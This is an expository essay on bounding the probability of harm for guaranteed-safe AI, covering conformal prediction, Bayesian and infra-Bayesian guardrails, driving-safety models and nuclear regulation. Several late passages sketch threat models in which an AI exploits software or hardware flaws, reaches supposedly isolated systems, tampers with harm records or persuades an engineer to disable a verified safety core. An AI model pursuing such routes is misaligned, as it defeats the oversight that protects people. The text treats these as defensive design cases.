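Conformal prediction puts a range around the output of any forecaster, including a neural network too complex to interpret. The engineer sets aside $n$ evenings not used in training and sorts the sizes of the forecaster's errors on them from smallest to largest. For a 95% range, the engineer takes the error at position $0.95(n+1)$, rounded up, and extends the range that far on either side of each new forecast. With 99 evenings, this is the 95th smallest error. If it is 0.6 MW and tonight's forecast is 12 MW, the range is 11.4 to 12.6 MW.

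The guarantee follows from a ranking argument. Suppose the 99 old evenings and tonight are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. Tonight's error is then equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds whatever the shape of demand or the quality of the forecaster, although a poor forecaster produces wide ranges. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

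For a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate, the engineer needs at least 9,999 past errors and, with exactly that many, must use the largest as the bound. This is about a third of the data that counting required, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the records the engineer might have collected. Any particular set of 9,999 has a 37% chance of giving a bound with a true miss rate above 1 in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 29,956 records, as many as counting required.

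The guarantee is also an average over evenings. If 4% of evenings are very cold, and the town's blackouts would happen on those evenings, a range that covers none of them but 99% of the others still covers about 95% of evenings overall.

Exchangeability fails when the order of events carries information. Errors collected in summer are of little use for estimating errors in January, and if demand grows every year, the latest error is likely to be among the largest. A controller can also break exchangeability, as when the town uses the ranges to set prices and households respond.

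*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) applies conformal calibration to robots that steer by camera. The system uses a short run of recent images to estimate the probability that the robot will stay safe over the coming frames, without access to its position or speed. The paper tests it on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and small physical cars. One design forecasts future images and then classifies them as safe or unsafe. On long forecasts, this did better than predicting safety directly from past images.

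But small forecasting errors compound, so the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. Exchangeability then fails even if the track stays the same. Mao and colleagues let the classifier adapt to the shifted images without new labels, and report that it stayed accurate and produced substantially fewer false positives. This kind of adaptation makes the classifier's answers more decisive without checking them against what happened next. A developer would still need newly labelled runs to know whether the stated probabilities hold after the change.

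### Bounding harm over plausible theories

The guardrail in the previous section's simulated game works with whole theories of how the world behaves, not with single quantities. Bengio and colleagues derive its guarantee from a property of Bayesian updating. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and its probability then rises or falls as it fits the data better or worse than the other theories.

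Misleading data can lower the posterior probability of the true theory, but rarely by much. Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the reciprocal of this probability never rises on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a game that doesn't favor the gambler, where the chance of ever multiplying the starting amount by 20 is at most 1 in 20. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability, however much data arrives. The data need not be independent.

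The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Because this total can't exceed 1, the true theory always stays in the set if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times its prior. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then at least as high as the real one.

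For example, suppose the two demand models from the first section, the plain bell curve and the one with a cold snap on 1 evening in 2,000, each have a prior of one half, and $\alpha$ is just under 0.025, which corresponds to 95% confidence. After five years without a cold snap, the second model still has a probability of about 29%, so it stays in the set, and the guardrail rejects a reserve of 7 MWh. It drops out after about 20 years without a cold snap. If the second model is correct, the chance of going 20 years without one is about 2.6%, within the 5% that the guarantee allows.

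Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was high enough in 10,000 episodes of the game, with actions chosen at random and with refusals and explosions switched off. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which is 99% at $\alpha = 0.00001$ and falls to zero at about $\alpha = 0.001$. At larger values of $\alpha$, the actual coverage was well above the guarantee. But for actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The high overall coverage came from the less dangerous actions, just as a demand range can cover 95% of evenings and miss the cold ones.

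Another comparison included a guardrail with access to the true theory, so its estimates were perfect. With a limit of 0.1 per action, it still allowed many deaths, because an episode can last 25 actions, and taking a 0.1 risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of dying. Even when the bound on each action is exact, the limit needs to take the number of actions into account.

When the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler bound holds. The probability of the true theory tends to 1 as observations accumulate. After some number of observations, the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true harm. The theorem doesn't give that number, so an engineer can't use it to tell whether there are already enough data.

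Records of harm can be a weak point. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the system records harm. While the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the set. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can then block even the first attempt at tampering.

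### When the true theory is not on the list

All of this assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, independent data lead the probabilities to settle on the theories closest to it. Closeness is measured by relative entropy, which depends heavily on common events.

Suppose demand follows the bell curve with cold snaps, but the list contains only two theories. One is the plain curve, and the other includes the cold snaps but puts average demand 0.03 MW too high. The plain curve is closer to the truth in relative entropy, because a small error on every evening outweighs a large one on 1 evening in 2,000. As records accumulate, the probabilities therefore shift towards the plain curve, which understates the risk of extreme demand by a factor of nearly 900.

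Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls the assumption a "sufficiently broad prior". He argues that the approach's probability estimates can converge on the right values with more computing power, without needing unlimited data, so safety could improve as computers do. This is an advantage over methods that need 82 years of records, but extra computing improves only the calculation over the listed theories and does not add any that are missing.

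Brittany Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), gives an example of how badly a learner can do without realizability. The learner predicts coin flips, assuming that they are independent with a fixed unknown bias. The actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability near 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but every flip in the next run lands on the other side.

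More data doesn't help. After 20 runs, or about a million flips, Hoeffding's inequality would put the probability of heads between 0.332 and 0.335, but the next million flips are all heads.

Gelb argues that real environments are never realizable, because a learner can't contain a full description of a world that is more complex than the learner and includes it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe a related difficulty with two learners. Suppose two neighbouring towns both run battery controllers, and each controller tries to learn the other's trading strategy from a list. A strategy that learns well against everything on the list may not be on the list. In that case, at least one controller has to use a strategy from outside the list, and the other faces an opponent that its theories leave out. Finding a natural list that avoids this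 is an open problem.

A reader of Gelb's essay objected that learners can sometimes identify a process they could never simulate. For example, one function might give the size of a network's largest fully connected group, and another the size of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell which one a process uses by querying it once with a fully connected network. The reply in the discussion was that the example is valid but contrived, since nobody could write down a learnable list of theories that includes an exact description of the universe. That reasoning seems right for a town's electricity.

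### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has helped develop since 2020, starts from a weaker assumption. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) proposes that a learner should only have to assume that the environment has some easily computed properties the learner can exploit, not that the environment itself is easy to compute.

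A hypothesis in this theory gives a credal set for each action instead of a single distribution. It can constrain one part of the world tightly and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis could be that evening demand stays below 13 MW with probability at least 0.9999, with no constraint on prices. A hypothesis is true if the real distribution always lies in its set, and several hypotheses can be true together.

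Decisions follow the worst case. If $h(x)$ is the set that hypothesis $h$ gives for action $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward when the outcome is $y$, the guaranteed value of the hypothesis is

$$V_h = \max_x \min_{P \in h(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[r(x,y)].$$

The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret after $T$ rounds is $T\,V_{h^*}$ minus its expected total reward, where $h^*$ is a true hypothesis. Regret therefore compares the learner with someone who knows $h^*$ but doesn't know which distribution nature will pick from it.

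Suppose the town sells its spare energy each day through one of two traders. One hypothesis is that trader A pays at least £100 a day on average and trader B may pay anything. The other is that B pays at least £120 a day on average and A may pay anything. Both traders can change their behaviour daily, even in response to what the town did last week. If only the hypothesis about A is true, a learner with low regret earns an average of at least £100 a day in the long run. If both are true, it earns at least £120. Even if A actually pays £150, the town is not guaranteed to earn that much.

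This replaces the assumption that tomorrow's probabilities equal yesterday's with the assumption that some hypothesis on the learner's list holds on every round. A hypothesis that allows any outcome always holds, but it guarantees only the worst possible value, so a useful guarantee needs a true hypothesis that is also informative. Supporters expect that a learner can include a rough but useful description of almost any environment, since the description may leave out whatever the learner can't model. Sceptics suspect that a hypothesis detailed enough to support good decisions would be nearly as hard to write as a full description. The supporters have the better case for the town, because a ceiling on demand is much simpler than a model of the people who create it. It is less clear whether anyone could write a comparable hypothesis for an AI system that gives medical or political advice.

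The theory also addresses the ticket problem in the previous section, where a buyer who judged by the worst case abandoned a good plan after hearing a report. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent keeps the value it would have gained in them as a fixed amount attached to each distribution.

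Suppose the buyer plans to buy the 40p ticket whatever the report, and then hears "agree". Buying now contributes $\tfrac12(q - 0.4)$ pounds to the expected profit, where $q$ is the unknown chance of heads after "agree". The purchase the buyer would have made after "disagree" contributes $\tfrac12(0.6 - q)$, so the total is 10p for every $q$. Refusing the ticket now would leave only the contribution from "disagree", which is −20p when $q$ is 1, so the buyer keeps to the plan.

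### What the learning theorems prove

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), a master's thesis, introduced this kind of learning for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It gives an algorithm and a regret bound for hypotheses that are linear constraints on the outcomes. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, as in ordinary bandit problems with linear rewards, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

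*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to general lists of hypotheses. Its estimator works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with a share of the total wealth, and the algorithm sets odds on the next outcome so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds keep straying outside the set that a true hypothesis allows, its bettor profits reliably. No bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so the total error of the odds, measured against a true hypothesis, is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of hypotheses and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises this limit only from 10.6 to 17.5.

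The market also needs a bettor who always bets on lower rewards. Suppose a true hypothesis allows any average reward above 0.7, and an option's actual average reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 breaks no constraint, so the other bettors can't profit from it, but a learner who relied on it would expect too much reward on every round.

For Markov decision processes with uncertain transitions, Appel and Kosoy obtained regret that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the best earlier bound grew with the 2/3 power. They measured regret against the guaranteed value because, in some of these processes, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one with the same rate exists.

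Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for one special case, in which actions are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that link the action to the average outcome. The algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is the best possible worst-case rate. They also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard. An earlier critical essay, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, had called the general guarantees provable at the time "pretty weak". The newer bounds are much stronger, though the polynomial-time algorithm covers only a narrow class of problems.

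Measuring performance by regret still leaves a difficulty for safety. The simplest algorithm in Kosoy and Pathak's paper keeps a set of average outcomes that it treats as possible. Before each block of rounds, it picks an action for which the set contains no outcome, if there is one, and otherwise the action with the best worst case. It repeats that action throughout the block and averages what happens. If the average falls outside the set, the algorithm enlarges the set to include it.

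The set starts out tiny, so the early worst cases are far too optimistic. This optimism is deliberate because it leads the learner to try actions with unknown results, and the learner never needs to find out about outcomes that don't occur. But the learned bound is unsound at first and expands only after an outcome falls outside it. A town that learned its demand range this way would find out that demand can reach 13.5 MW only after it had done so.

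The rate of learning is also slow by the standards of safety ceilings. If a blackout counts as a loss of 1 and regret is exactly $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants, then after 10,000 evenings the theorem allows 100 more blackouts than the best guaranteed policy would have, or 1 per 100 evenings. The excess falls to 1 in 10,000 after 100 million evenings, or about 274,000 years. Real learning may be much faster than this worst case. Still, a regret bound limits the total loss over a long run, while ARIA's ceiling applies to a deployment from its first day. Learning also can't help with harms that can happen only once, such as one that destroys the learner.

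### A first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. In their main experiment, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. One gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 option also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both safe and risky worlds possible but assigns them no probabilities. The Bayesian agent starts with a prior probability that the world is risky, and that prior may be wrong.

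| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent, because it kept avoiding a trap that was rarely present.

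The experiment doesn't test what happens when realizability fails, which is the problem that motivated the theory. Every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world, so the true one was always among them, and the Bayesian agent failed because its prior was far off. An environment with a trap that neither agent's hypotheses contained would show whether partial hypotheses help when realizability fails. In another test, the payout probabilities could change at every step within known ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 for one option and 0.4 to 0.8 for the other. The agent always took the second option, and would do so even if the first kept paying more. The paper defends this as correct when an adversary may control the payouts, and points out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would choose the same option. It also acknowledges that the agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so the agent doesn't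 yet achieve the rates in the theorems.

The Bayesian approach can relax realizability too. In the research poster *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen let each theory make predictions only about its own subject, such as the weather, and combine it with theories of other subjects. They prove that if the list of theories includes an accurate partial theory, the combined predictions converge on the truth whenever that theory is active. A version of Bengio and colleagues' harm bound also holds at those times, with probability $1-\delta$. This keeps a bound on each decision, which regret bounds lack, without requiring a complete theory of the world. Burgess and Cohen have not yet proved that the bound becomes tight as data accumulate, and it doesn't apply while the accurate theory is inactive. If a town's list covers demand and weather but not fires, the guarantee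 still doesn't cover the overheating battery.

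## How can the behaviour of people and adversaries be bounded?

Records of how people behaved are a poor guide to how they will behave, because people respond to the system that engineers are trying to prove safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explain in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* why this undermines simulators. Suppose a simulator of human traffic predicts one driving program's accident rate almost perfectly. An update then makes the program do something odd once in 100 million cases, which confuses nearby drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may well lack that reaction, because the old program never provoked it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them, so a good safety record could stop being evidence that the cars are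 safe.

### Listing what people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that the world model use nondeterminism instead of predicting people. It would give each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check every combination. A behaviour in the set may involve chance, such as missing one red light in a thousand. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable, and they point out that an accurate one would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

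This method can still work when people change their habits. If a driver's set of possible behaviours already includes aggressive driving, the proof still holds when the driver becomes aggressive.

But if the town's residents may do anything, somebody may cut the cable to the battery, and then no controller policy can prevent a blackout. Similarly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car in the middle lane, surrounded by other cars. It can't stop one of them from steering into it, and the only way to avoid that situation is to stay in the car park. A useful proof therefore has to exclude some things that people are physically able to do, and the modeller needs a reason for excluding them.

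### The distance to the car in front

The clearest practical case is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a driving model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. It formalises the legal duty of care, under which a driver must allow for other people's reasonable mistakes but not for everything they could do. It has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where you can't see well, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

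The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes as gently as the model allows. If the rear car travels at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac12 a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

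where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero, and

- $\rho$ is the response time, before the rear car starts to brake;
- $a$ is the most that the rear car accelerates during that time;
- $b_{\min}$ is the least that the rear car brakes afterwards;
- $b_{\max}$ is the most that the front car brakes.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

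Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the rear car takes 1 second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less, the required distance is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56 = 103 m. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term drops from 128 to 85 m and the distance to 60 m.

| Front car brakes at most | Rear car brakes at least 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at least 6 m/s² |
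|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 103 m | 60 m |
| 10 m/s² | 114 m | 71 m |
| 12 m/s² | 122 m | 79 m |
| No limit | 159 m | 116 m |

If cars are 5 m long and every driver keeps a 103 m gap, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour. With 60 m gaps, it carries about 1,660.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that keeps this distance and responds properly never hits the car in front:

1. Start from a moment when the gap is at least $d_{\min}$.
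2. If the gap later falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car has one response time in which to react, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder.
3. The formula ensures that this is enough, even if the front car begins its hardest braking at that moment.
4. The rear car goes on braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe.
5. The situation is now the same as in step 1, so the argument repeats for the whole journey.

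The rule also keeps the computation small. Ten road users with five possible behaviours each make nearly 10 million combinations. Under RSS, the car instead considers the other cars one at a time, works out how much each one limits its acceleration, and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once, and it would have to consider all its neighbours together.

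Other researchers have checked the mathematics. The case study *Slow Down, Move Over* uses a theorem prover to prove that the rule for following distance prevents collisions when the cars' control choices are nondeterministic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) identifies cases that the original formula doesn't cover and adds a term for them. The original formula compares the cars' stopping points, which is enough if the rear car has the weaker brakes. But suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With the same response time and acceleration as before, the original formula gives 17 m, but the safe distance is 23 m. At 17 m, the rear car's calculated stopping point is just behind the front car's, but the cars would collide before stopping.

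Apart from those cases, the proof is the same for every entry in the table, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Suppose a car keeps a 60 m gap because its makers assumed it could brake at 6 m/s², but on a wet road it can brake at only 4 m/s². If everything else goes as badly as the model allows, it hits the stationary car in front at about 67 km/h.

### Where the numbers come from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness. A higher assumed limit on how hard the front car can brake is more likely to hold, but it makes the car behind drive more cautiously. With no limit, the car behind would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would be unworkable in traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values, possibly different ones for wet roads, ice and snow.

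In the meantime, engineers have borrowed values from several places. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, published software for RSS, and its *Parameter Discussion* explains the software's starting values. The braking figures of 4 and 8 m/s² are a rule of thumb from German driving schools. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², but Intel didn't adopt that value because a wide gap between the two braking figures would keep the car out of dense traffic.

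Intel's limits on sideways movement are an even clearer example of choosing an assumption to get the desired result. A car 2 m wide in a 3 m lane has half a metre to spare on each side. If the model assumed that drivers might swerve harder, it would treat two cars side by side as already too close. Intel therefore chose values that fit into half a metre: 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for correcting it. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a study of recorded German motorway traffic, uses 1.5 m/s² for both. The margins are still almost the same, 0.5 m and 0.54 m, because Intel allows other drivers 2 seconds to respond and the motorway study allows 0.6. A driver who accelerated sideways at 1.5 m/s² for 2 seconds would move 3 m, the full width of the lane.

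The motorway study also set the rear car's braking at 6 m/s² so that the formula would roughly match a German rule for drivers, which is to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. At 100 km/h the rule gives 50 m and the formula gives 48 m. Some pairs of cars in the recordings were still closer than the RSS formula allows, which does not necessarily mean that anyone braked harder than the model assumes. But a car that kept the RSS distance would be more cautious than some of the drivers around it, and they may cut into the gap.

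RSS parameters therefore reflect customs as well as physics. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), a paper in favour of RSS, describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates parts of RSS as a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

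### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

The IEEE, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, tried to settle the question for the whole industry with IEEE 2846. Its January overview defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022). For each common situation it considered, such as following a car, passing a cyclist or approaching a crossing hidden by a parked bus, the working group listed which properties of other road users a developer must make assumptions about, including their speed, braking, turning and response time.

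The overview gives these limits, such as the maximum braking rate of the vehicle in front, as symbols without numbers. The working group knew of only two comparable numbers in regulation at the time. A United Nations rule treats braking harder than 5 m/s² by an automated lane-keeping system as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². In the example above, a car that assumed 10 m/s² instead of 8 would need a gap 11 m longer.

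The group also reviewed 30 documents with measurements of how people move. Pedestrians' average speeds at crossings were between 1.5 and 1.9 m/s, one study of people crossing against the rules found a maximum of 4.6 m/s, and the highest running speed was 12.4 m/s, which only the world's fastest sprinters reach. Somebody standing 3 m from the car's path would reach it in 2 seconds at 1.5 m/s, but in a quarter of a second at 12.4 m/s, which is less than the 1-second response time in Intel's software. A car that allowed for sprinters everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every pavement. But the definition gives no threshold for how rare a behaviour must be before a developer may ignore it.

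IEEE published the standard in April 2022. It specifies which assumptions developers have to state but leaves them to choose most of the values. A later guide, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), covers how developers can find and validate suitable values for each situation. According to the working group's web page, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

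### What the critics found

Koopman and colleagues, who included an Intel employee and had funding from Intel, wrote the most detailed critique. They point out that most cars can't brake harder than about 9.8 m/s² (1 g), but that this is probably not true of every car on the road. Better tyres, new brakes or a driver with strong legs can raise the figure, and a falling boulder can stop a car faster than any brakes. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, for example if the front car brakes on a cleared tyre track while the rear one is slightly to the side, on ice.

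They calculated the following distance at 25 m/s (90 km/h) for many combinations of braking and grip. If the rear car brakes at 0.6 g or more and the front car at 1 g or less, the distance is about 40 m. If the rear car is on ice and the front car has good grip and no limit on its brakes, it is 727 m. Using the single worst case for all roads would require a 727 m gap even on a dry summer day, which nobody would accept.

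One solution is to divide driving conditions into small regions, such as flat dry road or an icy hill, each with its own bounds and proof. The car then estimates which region it is in, and can use evidence other than measurements to do so. For example, a ball rolling into the street makes it much more likely that a child is nearby, so the car should slow to a crawl. The car needs such evidence because ignoring the possibility of a hidden child would be reckless, but assuming that every parked car hides one would bring the city to a standstill.

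Koopman and colleagues accept that this may look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere. They prefer it to choosing "worst" values that only probably hold, which they say "simply buries the problem". The separation makes the weak point visible, but the proof for dry road still does not apply on an icy one. An upper bound on the probability of harm therefore depends on how often the car picks the wrong region. They leave the mathematics of that choice to future work.

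*SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting system, estimates the limits from nearby cars' recorded movements, to avoid being overcautious. The estimates adapt to the weather and local habits, but they can be unreliable as bounds, because ten seconds of gentle cruising is no evidence of how hard a driver can brake.

### Fault and harm

RSS also excludes some behaviour because any resulting accident would be somebody else's fault. It guarantees that the automated car never causes an accident, but the car can still be in one that someone else causes. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a similar approach by Althoff and colleagues, who calculate everywhere another road user could reach but leave out any behaviour that would make that user solely responsible for a crash.

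A specification that limits the probability of harm has to count other people's mistakes too, even though fault is a sensible standard for courts and insurers. Suppose that once in a million hours of driving, a front car brakes harder than the assumed limit while the gap is at its minimum, and that one in a hundred of the resulting crashes kills somebody. Those crashes alone would cause 1 death per 100 million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will want automated cars to cause no more than 1 per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate with human drivers. To meet such a ceiling, a developer needs evidence about how often people break the assumptions, which a rule about blame doesn't provide.

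Engineers can sometimes make an assumption about behaviour hold by physically limiting what people can do. If a town has 4,000 electricity connections, each with a breaker that trips at 3.25 kW, total demand can't exceed 13 MW unless people tamper with the breakers. Cars are harder to limit in this way. Intel doubts that it is possible or tolerable to stop cars from braking as hard as they physically can. Koopman and colleagues add that too strict a cap on braking would lengthen stopping distances and cause other crashes, including single-car ones.

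### Attackers and unknown flaws

Past frequencies are little help against attackers, because they look for the cases that a model leaves out. Criminals who discover a flaw that nobody has used in ten years may use it everywhere within a week. Security engineers therefore use a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Dalrymple and colleagues include one in the world model for an AI system that translates programs between programming languages.

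For the battery, the threat model might let an attacker send any message over the network at any time, but not enter the building or forge the engineers' digital signature.

Critics of Dalrymple's plan have objected that software also has unknown flaws, which an AI system might use to tamper with the computer it runs on. They asked whether the world model would have to list every flaw in advance, which would be impossible. The reply is that the model needn't identify any flaw, because it can assume that any software outside a small verified core may be flawed and could do anything.

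Suppose the battery's core is a short program, and engineers have proved that it blocks any sale that would leave less than 6 MWh. Even if an attacker controls all of the trading software, which may have a million lines and hundreds of flaws, the battery won't sell its reserve. But the attacker could tell the battery not to charge overnight, leaving the town with no reserve that evening, so the core has to control charging as well. Engineers have to extend the core for each new way of causing a blackout, while keeping it small enough to verify.

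The verifier can also judge one action at a time. Showing that a particular action can't exploit a flaw is easier than showing that no flaw exists. If the AI may send the battery only one of 20 fixed commands, engineers can check how the receiving program handles each one. They can't check every possible file, so the verifier has to reject the action if the AI may send any file. Supporters hope that training under such a verifier would teach AI systems to prefer simple actions that are easy to check. Sceptics doubt that a system restricted in this way could compete with ordinary software, and nobody has yet demonstrated this approach on a large scale.

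The core's proof assumes that the hardware works as designed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware underneath. In one well-known attack, a program reads the same row of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want proofs that extend down to processors, memory and sensors, with hardware that reveals tampering.

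### Other AI agents

An AI agent can be both a participant in the world, like another driver, and a possible attacker. In 2026, AI agents reached systems that their developers had assumed were isolated from them. A modeller should therefore treat isolation like any other assumption, and model the agent as able to reach the network unless a verified part of the system prevents it.

Copies of one AI system also need a joint bound. Suppose ten factories in the town use the same AI purchasing agent, and each can move 0.2 MW of demand into the evening. Copies that see the same price may well choose the same hour, which ten human managers would rarely do, and an attacker who controls one copy may control them all. A sound model therefore has to allow for an extra 2 MW at once, which would take 4 MWh from the battery over the two-hour peak.

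A conversation with a person is the hardest channel to bound. If an engineer can switch off the core and also reads whatever the AI writes, a sound model has to include everything that any message might persuade the engineer to do. Nobody knows how to make that set of actions small. The town can restrict the channel, such as by letting the AI submit only a schedule of hourly sales, or it can require two people to approve any override, one of whom never sees the AI's messages.

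## What did nuclear regulation learn from requiring bounding models?

Nuclear reactors give a cleaner test of bounding than traffic does, because water and steel behave the same way whatever rules engineers write. Since 1974, US law has required reactor owners to show by calculation that the fuel would survive the loss of its cooling water. At first they had to use a prescribed set of pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, has also accepted realistic predictions with a stated uncertainty.

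### The accident and its limits

Reactor fuel sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, and water flowing past them under high pressure carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps releasing heat, about 4% of full power after ten seconds and 1% after three hours. An emergency system has to pump in new water before the cladding gets too hot, because hot cladding reacts with steam. This reaction makes the cladding brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat.

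The limits appear in *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, a rule dating from 4 January 1974 in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and the calculated oxidation may not exceed 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. Other clauses limit hydrogen and require that the core stay coolable. These limits are the safety specification, and the calculation owners must perform is the world model.

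The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, chose the 2,200 °F limit after a public hearing. It was lower than any of the four reactor manufacturers wanted. According to staff slides in the NRC's *Meeting with Stakeholders Regarding Potential Changes to 50.46 Criteria and Evaluation Model* (2002), in 1973 Westinghouse wanted a limit of at least 2,700 °F, Combustion Engineering 2,500 °F and Babcock and Wilcox 2,400 °F, while General Electric wanted to keep the interim limit of 2,300 °F. The commissioners thought the best guarantee that cladding would stay in one piece was that it could still bend. They found the strength and thermal shock tests reassuring, but thought that relying on them would involve "an assumption of knowledge" about the accident that nobody had.

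### Pessimism written into law

The prescribed calculation is in the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, which lists about 40 required or acceptable features. Among other things, engineers must assume that:

- the reactor has been running continuously at 102% of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring it;
- the fuel's radioactive products give off 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 draft standard predicts;
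- the most damaging single failure has disabled part of the emergency cooling;
- emergency water injected during an early phase of the accident never reaches the core;
- a spot on a fuel rod that has lost its most efficient kind of cooling does not regain it while the reactor is losing pressure, even if the calculated conditions would allow it.

Appendix K is a simpler kind of bounding model than an interval or a credal set. The calculation gives one temperature for each break, and engineers treat it as an upper limit because they chose pessimistic inputs.

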